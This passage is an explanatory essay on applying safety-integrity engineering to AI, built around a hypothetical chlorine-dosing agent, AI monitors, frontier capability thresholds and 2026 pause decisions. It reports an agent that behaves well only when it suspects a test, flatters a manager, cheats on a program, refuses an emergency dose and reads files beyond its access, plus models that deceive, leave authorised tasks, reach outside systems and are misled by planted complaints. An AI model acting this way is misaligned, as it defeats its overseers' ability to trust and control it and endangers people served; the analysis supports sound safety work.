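At one dangerous change in 10,000, each limiter has to act 3.65 times a year, which puts it in high-demand mode, on the hourly scale. If a valve sticks, the next dangerous change arrives after about 100 days on average, probably before a yearly test would find the fault. Nearly every dangerous failure of the limiter then leads to a poisoning, so the limiter may fail no more often than the company tolerates poisonings:

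10⁻⁴ ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ an hour

This is still SIL 3, but close to SIL 4. With yearly tests, the pair of valves would fail about five times too often.

The stricter requirement stays the same if the agent gets worse, so a limiter that meets it is good enough whether the agent makes four dangerous changes a year or 400. The supplier's agent that behaved well only when it suspected a test would make about 33 dangerous changes a year at each plant. A company that doubts its test results could therefore build for high demand from the start and take no credit for the agent's good behaviour. This works only up to a point, because operators tend to switch off a guard that keeps interrupting them.

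A limiter also offers some protection from attackers. It doesn't read customers' complaints, so a complaint that misleads the agent has no effect on it. Suppose an attacker uses such a complaint to get the agent to make a dangerous change at all 1,000 plants in one afternoon. With a PFD of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ and independent limiters, the chance that at least one town receives the overdose is about 24%. That is still far too high for a single afternoon, but without limiters all 1,000 towns would receive it. The protection disappears if the attacker or the agent can change the limiter's settings, so the limiter should have its own sensor and no connection to the network.

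### How the standards treat AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, covers three cases: AI inside a safety function, a safety function without AI that protects people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps developers design safety functions. The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology requires additional methods, which are available. For class III, no adequate methods were known when the report came out.

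One product can contain components from more than one class. The ordinary code libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III. A general-purpose language model probably belongs in class III, because nobody can yet list the properties that would make it safe and show that it has them.

What developers must do depends on the class and on the AI's role:

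| Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: part of a safety function | Existing standards | Extra requirements | No adequate methods known |
| B: used only to develop a safety function | Existing standards | Extra requirements | No adequate methods known |
| C: outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Extra requirements | No adequate methods known |
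| D: separated, so that it has no effect on the safety function | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The dosing agent looks like role C, because ISO/IEC's example of that role is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. If the agent is class III, adding a limiter doesn't by itself move it out of the column where no adequate methods are known. The company could argue for role D if it built the limiter for high demand, since the requirement would no longer depend on how often the agent erred. That seems reasonable, but an assessor might disagree because ISO/IEC's example of role D is sandboxed software, which has much less influence over the plant than an agent that controls its valves.

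The third edition of IEC 61508 uses the same classes. According to the IEC's 2025 draft, Part 1 applies on its own to class I software, and together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II. The IEC has not listed a result for November's vote on Part 1 and still describes the edition as in development, so the wording on AI is not yet certain.

For class III, the draft of Part 1 has only a note that the IEC will allow SILs for the hardware that runs such software. The IEC's draft scope for the software part mentions class III alongside class II but doesn't say what class III developers should do. A company with a class III model can therefore separate it from the safety function and rely on a conventional guard. It might also avoid running the model at all by working out what the model has learned and writing that as ordinary software, which ISO/IEC mentions people sometimes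 do. The water company could do this if the agent's skill came down to a few dosing rules.

TS 22440 is meant to turn the technical report's guidance into requirements. According to a BSI notice, it applies to all types of AI unless stated otherwise, with specific detail on machine learning. The requirements are in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which was registered as a project in May 2024. The worked examples are in Part 3, which was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. The 61508 Association expects the new edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027, so it could appear before the specification that developers need for class II.

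Other industries are similarly cautious. In June, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, which gives guidance on managing the risks of machine learning in medical devices, but it does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 leaves each project to make its own argument for safety. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies use AI on railways only where safety doesn't depend on it. It also notes that accuracy targets for AI models are typically 80% to 99%, far short of what any SIL requires. Accuracy is measured per decision and SIL failure rates per hour, but the gap remains after converting between them. A dosing agent that was 99% accurate would make a mistake every day at each plant.

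### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that developers should treat the AI as an untrusted black box and rest the case for safety on the parts of the system that engineers understand. They think developers misdirect their effort by trying to make the AI itself trustworthy as it takes over more of a system. A self-driving car consists mostly of parts that engineers understand, but a chatbot may have little besides the model, so its developers tend to put the safeguards into the model as well.

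Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) argues that relying on fine-tuning for safety gives weak assurance, because training can't remove a huge number of defects that are each rare. It compares this to letting a fox guard the henhouse. It recommends defining a region of safe operation from a few external measurements. Operators of a nuclear reactor can tell whether the core is safe from its temperatures, pressures, flows and nuclear activity, without modelling everything inside it. A safeguard can check the same measurements, and it works best where checking a result is much easier than producing it. For example, it is trivial to compare a chlorine concentration with a limit, even when calculating the right dose for a changing river is difficult.

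Their case for guards is strong, but they also call the alignment of opaque models intractable, and the table for the dosing agent supports a less one-sided view. Over most of its range, each tenfold improvement in the agent lowers the requirement on the limiter by a factor of ten. Developers have reduced some kinds of misbehaviour by that much through training, though nobody can be sure how much of the improvement is real. Training and guards can both reduce the risk, as long as the company doesn't rely on a rate for the agent that it can't support.

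According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to do what its specification required. Accidents have come from requirements that missed a hazard. In the 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. A limiter could likewise meet SIL 3 in every respect and still let people fall ill, because its requirements did not include preventing underdosing.

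### Working back to a target for the model

Sometimes a guard can't meet the whole safety requirement, so the model needs its own target. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives one for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. A neural network examines 12 camera images as the aircraft approaches. If it finds the sign in at least 6 of them, the system alerts the crew.

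The derivation starts from the harm that a malfunction of the alert could cause. Pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so the safety assessment rates a malfunction as minor and allows one per 1,000 flight-hours. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, divides this allowance among the parts of the system. The share for missed signs is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

The system misses a sign if the network fails on at least 7 of the 12 images. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, then

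P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. The highest p that meets the target is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin and calculates that checking it takes about 26,400 independent samples. A network that misses one image in ten would be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

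The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent from one image to the next. Low sun that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. If the network always missed either all 12 images or none, a miss rate of 0.1 per image would mean missing one sign in ten, 500 times the target. Pai accepts that the images are not independent and uses the assumption only to write the requirements, which developers must then verify on real sequences of images. By the zero-failure rule, that would take about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign, which is a large number but quite possible.

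Pai also leaves out false alarms for now, and admits that this makes the requirements too optimistic. Still, the method gives developers a reason to choose one accuracy target over another. It also shows that the target can be this loose because a pilot is already watching for the sign. For the dosing agent, the water company could choose a SIL 2 limiter and work back from it to the agent's target of one dangerous change in a million.

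### What a simple guard can recognise

A conventional guard works only if engineers can state the hazard in physical or logical terms and there is a safe state to fall back on. Neither condition is quite as simple as it sounds, even at the water plant.

Shutting the valve is safe only while the town has treated water in storage. After that, bacteria become the danger. ISO/IEC suggests either a null action, such as switching the power off, or a back-up controller that doesn't use AI. The company could keep its old dosing controller and switch to it whenever the concentration was too high or too low. This would also deal with underdosing, but somebody would have to maintain the old controller for years.

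Delay is another problem. Suppose an overdose raises the concentration by 0.1 milligrams per litre every minute, and water takes 20 minutes to reach the sensor. By the time the sensor shows the limit, water already in the pipe exceeds it by up to 2 milligrams per litre. ISO/IEC therefore warns that a fixed limit on an output usually isn't appropriate for systems that respond slowly. The guard has to act early enough for the plant to return to a safe state, which means blocking some doses that would have been harmless.

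Tight limits also have drawbacks. If the guard allows only the doses the old controller would have chosen, the agent can't improve on that controller. And when sewage enters the river, the right dose may be above the normal maximum, so a limiter set at that maximum would block it. The company could give operators a key to override the limiter, but the key would need protection too.

Outside physical plants, these conditions are often much harder to meet:

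| Work | What a simple guard could check | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing chlorine | Concentration and rate of change | The old controller |
| Reading company files | A list of permissions | Refuse access |
| Writing software | Tests, forbidden commands | Don't install it |
| Medical advice | A few dangerous drug combinations | Refer to a doctor, at the cost of delay |
| Scientific research | Orders for listed materials | Stop, though the knowledge may already be out |
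| Persuasion | Almost nothing | None once people have read it |

For software, the guard covers only part of the hazard. A program can check that new code passes its tests, but the tests may miss a subtle flaw that lets an attacker in. Mathematical proof is one exception, because a fairly small program can check every step of a proof that an AI writes in a formal language. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that for most office work it is hard even to specify a correct answer, and that people often recognise one only when they see it.

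Sometimes an AI's answer is harmful because it is correct, as with working instructions for making a biological weapon. No measurement of quality would flag such an answer, and a list of forbidden words would miss a careful paraphrase. Harmful persuasion is even harder to detect, because an honest argument and a manipulative one can use the same words, and the harm may consist of thousands of people each changing their minds slightly. Bloomfield and Rushby want individual systems to have guards, but they also want society to become more resilient to such harms. They regard superintelligence as remote, which has become harder to defend since October 2025, but their argument for guards doesn't depend on that view.

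The limiter would have stopped none of the four unwanted behaviours in the dosing agent's one bad week. Access controls would have prevented one of them by keeping the agent out of the 30 maintenance files. No simple guard would have stopped the other three: flattering the manager, cheating on the program and refusing the emergency dose.

### A guard that is itself an AI model

Where no simple program can recognise the harm, developers can have another AI model check the agent's work. ISO/IEC allows monitors that use AI, but expects developers to justify how independent the monitors are from the system they watch. Bloomfield and Rushby go further, saying that an AI guard should be different in kind from the main system and demonstrably more reliable.

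An AI monitor lacks most of the limiter's advantages. It is AI inside a safety function, so if it is class III, no adequate methods exist for developing it, and nobody can properly assign it a SIL. The developer must again measure a model's failure rate, although this is easier than before. By the zero-failure rule, 300 harmful examples without a miss would support a miss rate below 1 in 100, but the examples would have to resemble harmful actions that the agent has not yet tried.

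The larger difficulty is that the monitor and the agent may share blind spots. If the monitor misses 1 in 100 harmful actions in tests, but a tenth of the agent's own harmful actions look innocent to both models, at least ten times as many will get through as expected from the tests. One of ISO/IEC's examples is a smaller network trained on the main model's output to predict how far to trust it, which could easily inherit the main model's mistakes.

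False alarms are a problem in service as well as in trials. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the fleet's dosing changes would give operators 100 false alarms a day, and the operators would soon stop taking its alarms seriously.

AI monitors are still worth having, especially where the alternative is no guard at all. Lundteigen caps the credit for ordinary control systems at a factor of ten, which is a sensible limit for AI monitors too. The water company could claim that credit for an AI monitor reviewing the agent's changes only if the monitor didn't make the same mistakes as the agent, and it would still need the limiter behind both.

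## Capability thresholds compared with failure-rate targets

No limiter can detect a working recipe for a biological weapon, so for harms of this kind AI companies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. Anthropic published the first framework based on these thresholds in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that 11 companies have since followed.

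*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define when a severe risk becomes intolerable unless it is reduced. That commitment was closer to setting a tolerable level of risk, but the companies mostly published lists of capabilities.

### What triggers a level, and what follows

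The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, according to a summary by the software vendor Future AGI (2026). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds protections.

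| Company | Trigger | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Filters requests, controls access, hunts for jailbreaks, secures the weights |
| Anthropic | A model could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to develop new weapons of this kind | Extends those protections to more kinds of use |
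| Anthropic | People rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe more likely | Reports on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's researchers at up to five times the cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Logs all critical development work, tests alignment, publishes the results for outside review |
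| OpenAI | High capability | Has sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical capability | Has safeguards during development too |
| Google | A critical capability level for misuse, AI research or misalignment | Reviews a safety case before general release |

For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 at the High level for biological and chemical risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists the safeguards, which included training the model to refuse, live monitoring and action against users' accounts.

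Some capability triggers are quite precise. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year of AI progress matched the gain from a ninefold increase in scale, a year at double that pace would match the gain from an 81-fold increase. The safety requirements lack comparable numbers. For each of its four thresholds, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not follow, but it does not specify a tolerable probability of that harm. Google aims to keep the remaining risk at "acceptable levels". OpenAI's 2025 framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not attach a frequency to it.

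In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced regular Risk Reports that would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But the central claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, are expressed in words, not numbers. The report says it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects all its behaviour, and that any catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 5%, another takes it to mean 0.1%, and both think mitigation would work 60% of the time, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 2% and 0.04%. Both readers could accept the whole argument even though their estimates differ by a factor of 50.

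### Are these levels the counterpart of SILs?

Feakins and colleagues call Anthropic's and Google's levels a potential analogue of SILs. The levels do resemble SILs, because in both schemes greater danger brings stricter requirements, and a company can look up roughly what each level requires.

Engineers derive a SIL from a tolerable accident frequency, whereas a developer who assigns a capability level starts from what the model can do and looks up the safeguards for that level. This method doesn't require anyone to decide how often the harm may happen or how often the safeguards may fail to prevent it.

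Suppose the dosing agent runs on a model that OpenAI rates High for biological risk. The model's safeguards, which include filters against weapon recipes and a system for banning users, don't make a dangerous chlorine dose any less likely. If the agent ran on a small, old model that reached no threshold, the frameworks would require nothing, even though that model might well make more dosing mistakes. The relay that shuts off a furnace's fuel has no dangerous abilities either, but it may still need SIL 3 because a SIL depends on what happens if the equipment fails.

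Anthropic's sabotage threshold is closest to an engineer's view because it depends partly on how much people rely on a system and what the system can access, which is a little like exposure in ISO 26262. But the threshold concerns harm on the scale of a later global catastrophe, so the poisoning of a single town would not count.

SILs also have gaps. Each one applies to a single safety function in a particular installation and addresses a hazard that engineers have already identified. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know most of its uses, so it is sensible to start by asking what the worst user could do with it. Most capability thresholds also concern deliberate misuse, which IEC 61508 leaves to other standards.

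Raman and colleagues point out that capability thresholds can contain an unstated tolerance for risk. The risk graph in IEC 61508 can too, but somebody calibrated the graph to a frequency, and an assessor can ask what it was. If Anthropic's researchers had a frequency in mind when they chose "significantly help", they have not published it.

Feakins and colleagues note that industry standards usually underpin SILs, whereas AI companies set their own levels under voluntary commitments. They suggest common standards for the separate hazards within each level, much as carmakers share ISO 26262.

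### Deriving a threshold from a tolerable risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in 2024 that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A developer would first decide what probability of a given harm is tolerable, then work out which capabilities would push the probability above that level. It would still base most release decisions on capability tests, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk.

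The following numbers are invented. Suppose that people tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that somebody uses a model to start a deadly outbreak, and that 1,000 people a year would try. Let u be the amount by which the model raises each person's chance of success, and f the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. Then

1,000 × u × f ≤ 10⁻⁴

| How much the model raises each person's chance of success (u) | Outbreaks without safeguards | Share of attempts the safeguards may let through (f) |
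|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 years | All |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 a year | 1 in 10,000 |

The first row gives the capability threshold, above which a model needs safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) summarises a similar pairing proposed by Campos and colleagues (2025). A developer chooses one measurable stand-in for the level of risk and another for the strength of the safeguards. If the risk measure reaches a set value, the safeguard measure must reach a matching value. If it can't, the developer pauses.

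The last column is an ordinary SIL calculation, done the same way as the pressure vessel's PFD. In the third row, the model would cause 0.1 outbreaks a year without safeguards, and dividing the tolerable frequency by that figure gives 10⁻³. Adding a tolerable frequency turns a capability threshold into a reliability target for the safeguards. The target is less stable than a valve's, because one published jailbreak can raise f from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1 overnight.

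Raman and colleagues cover a wider range of harms, including discrimination and misinformation, for which a yearly frequency of deaths means little. They recommend estimating likelihood and severity where possible, supplementing these estimates with qualitative judgement, and involving many groups in setting the limits.

### Can an uncertain estimate bind anyone?

Nobody knows how many people would try to start an outbreak with a model's help. If the true number is 10,000 rather than 1,000, every entry in the last column is ten times too lenient. Raman and colleagues concede that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range when a regulator wants a single threshold.

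An early version of Anthropic's policy required a sixfold margin in scale before a model reached a dangerous ability. After a year, the company admitted its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence and changed the policy. Models' abilities are also becoming harder to judge. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

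Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers should put a figure on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and then update it. They accept that people would dispute any number a company published, and see this as largely the reason to publish one, because critics can examine a number. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop.

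Collman and colleagues' charge of unreasonable confidence is partly about wording. They insert "we believe" into Anthropic's statement that a set of safeguards "is appropriate" for its models, and "we assess to" into Google's description of what it would do with models that pose severe risks. The additions matter because a capability test can miss an ability that users later bring out, so a score below the threshold doesn't prove that the model is below it. None of the five frameworks they reviewed specified an acceptable level of remaining risk or a process for producing probabilities.

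Those were versions from 2023 to early 2025. Anthropic now promises to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, which addresses part of the complaint, but it still hasn't set a limit to compare that risk with.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the tolerable frequency with the estimate of the actual risk. People can choose a tolerable frequency without any accident data, as British ministers more or less did for Canvey Island. The lack of data affects only the estimate. An AI company could publish a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and admit that it cannot show whether it meets the limit. That would be awkward, but it is close to the candour that Littlewood and Strigini wanted from aviation.

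Using the estimate to decide on a release is riskier. A company that needs an estimate of 10⁻⁴ to launch will be tempted to find an analysis that produces it. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. An estimate from someone with no stake in the launch would deserve more weight.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because it used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk.

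The scores measure distance from one particular ideal, and Campos, whose proposal supplied the benchmark, also helped write the assessment. The scorers checked for written commitments, so a company with good practices but few commitments on paper would score badly. The assessment also predates Anthropic's rewrite. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers much more than these documents, again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed three companies, but it ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment.

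### Marginal risk and moving baselines

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite accepts that Anthropic had let people think it was committed to pausing unilaterally.

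Anthropic makes a serious argument that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. GovAI thinks, on balance, that it is better to be honest about this than to retain promises that Anthropic wouldn't keep.

Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly by marginal risk, the harm its models add to what other companies' models would cause anyway. This measure is reasonable for a single decision, but if every company uses it, total harm can rise without limit. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively.

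Suppose water companies may buy any dosing agent that is at most 20% more dangerous than the worst one already in use. Each new agent becomes the baseline for the next. After 13 purchases at the 20% limit, the rate of dangerous changes would be almost eleven times as high, an increase of more than one safety integrity level.

The baseline can also hide a risk even when it stays the same. Suppose five companies each sell a model that could help somebody start an outbreak, and together the models cause one outbreak a century. If any one company withdrew its model, attackers would switch to another, so each company can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is about zero.

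A fixed baseline avoids both problems. Under the French railways' GAMAB rule, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing one, so the standard can't fall. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons also uses a fixed baseline, comparing a model's help with the help available in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. By that test, all five models in the example could cross the threshold. The decision to release one of them could still depend on what competitors do.

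Anthropic has put some limits on this argument. If it thinks the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, it has to publish that view, compare its own safeguards with competitors' and explain the benefits of continuing. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, its board and a separate oversight trust must both approve. And if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. These rules make the reasoning visible, but they don't limit the total risk.

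### Thresholds in law

The EU lets developers of the riskiest general-purpose models show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a code of practice. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, wrote a sample framework based mainly on that code. Under this framework, the developer compares its test results with a set of risk tiers, checks that its safeguards match the tier, adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. The code requires tiers that are measurable and defined by capabilities, but estimates of risk are optional, so a company can comply without stating a probability.

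California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law may discourage companies from committing to a failure rate, because an exact commitment is easier to violate than a vague one.

SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. HSE's limit also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency. SB 53 gives no frequency, so its threshold can't be plotted as a limit on an F-N chart, which shows frequency against number of deaths.

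There is a reasonable case for leaving failure-rate targets unset for now. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. Companies disclose their practices and the state checks their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. If these laws produce good incident records, regulators will be able to use them to estimate how often incidents occur.

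Federal proposals have also mostly graded danger without specifying a failure rate. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's request for mandatory "capability-based" rules. An Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October includes limits on casualties and damage. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November, models its hazard levels on nuclear and biosafety categories. Biosafety levels match a laboratory's precautions to the organisms it handles, so they resemble capability thresholds more than SILs.

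### Decisions to stop in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests and that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

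OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* followed on 28 September. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run on a leading model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines meet one of Feakins and colleagues' main objections, that developers tend to write AI safety cases when a model is ready for release and include little about how they built it.

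卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team argues that its alignment work, sandboxes and monitoring are good enough. Someone else then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with an independent view of the risk, and the team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the training run. Like paired limiters, these vetoes are only partly independent, because the leaders share an employer and a launch date, and often rely on the same evidence.

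One of the rules is a safety function in the engineers' sense. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically. The demand and the action are both defined, and a paused run is a safe state for most purposes. OpenAI could test the mechanism by injecting false alerts, much as a plant exercises a shutdown valve. By the zero-failure rule, 300 alerts that each led to a pause would support a PFD below 1 in 100. That figure would cover only the pause. The monitor must still raise the alert, and it would have the same problems as any AI guard.

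On the same day, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

OpenAI applied an alignment threshold when it stopped the release because of how the model behaved. A capability threshold would have allowed the release with enough safeguards. The decision also shows that a company can enforce an alignment threshold at some commercial cost. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the low cheating rate that Gray Swan measured is some outside evidence that the newer model behaves well. But unless OpenAI publishes its standard as a number, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the difference between the two decisions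 came from a change in the model and how much from a change in the standard.
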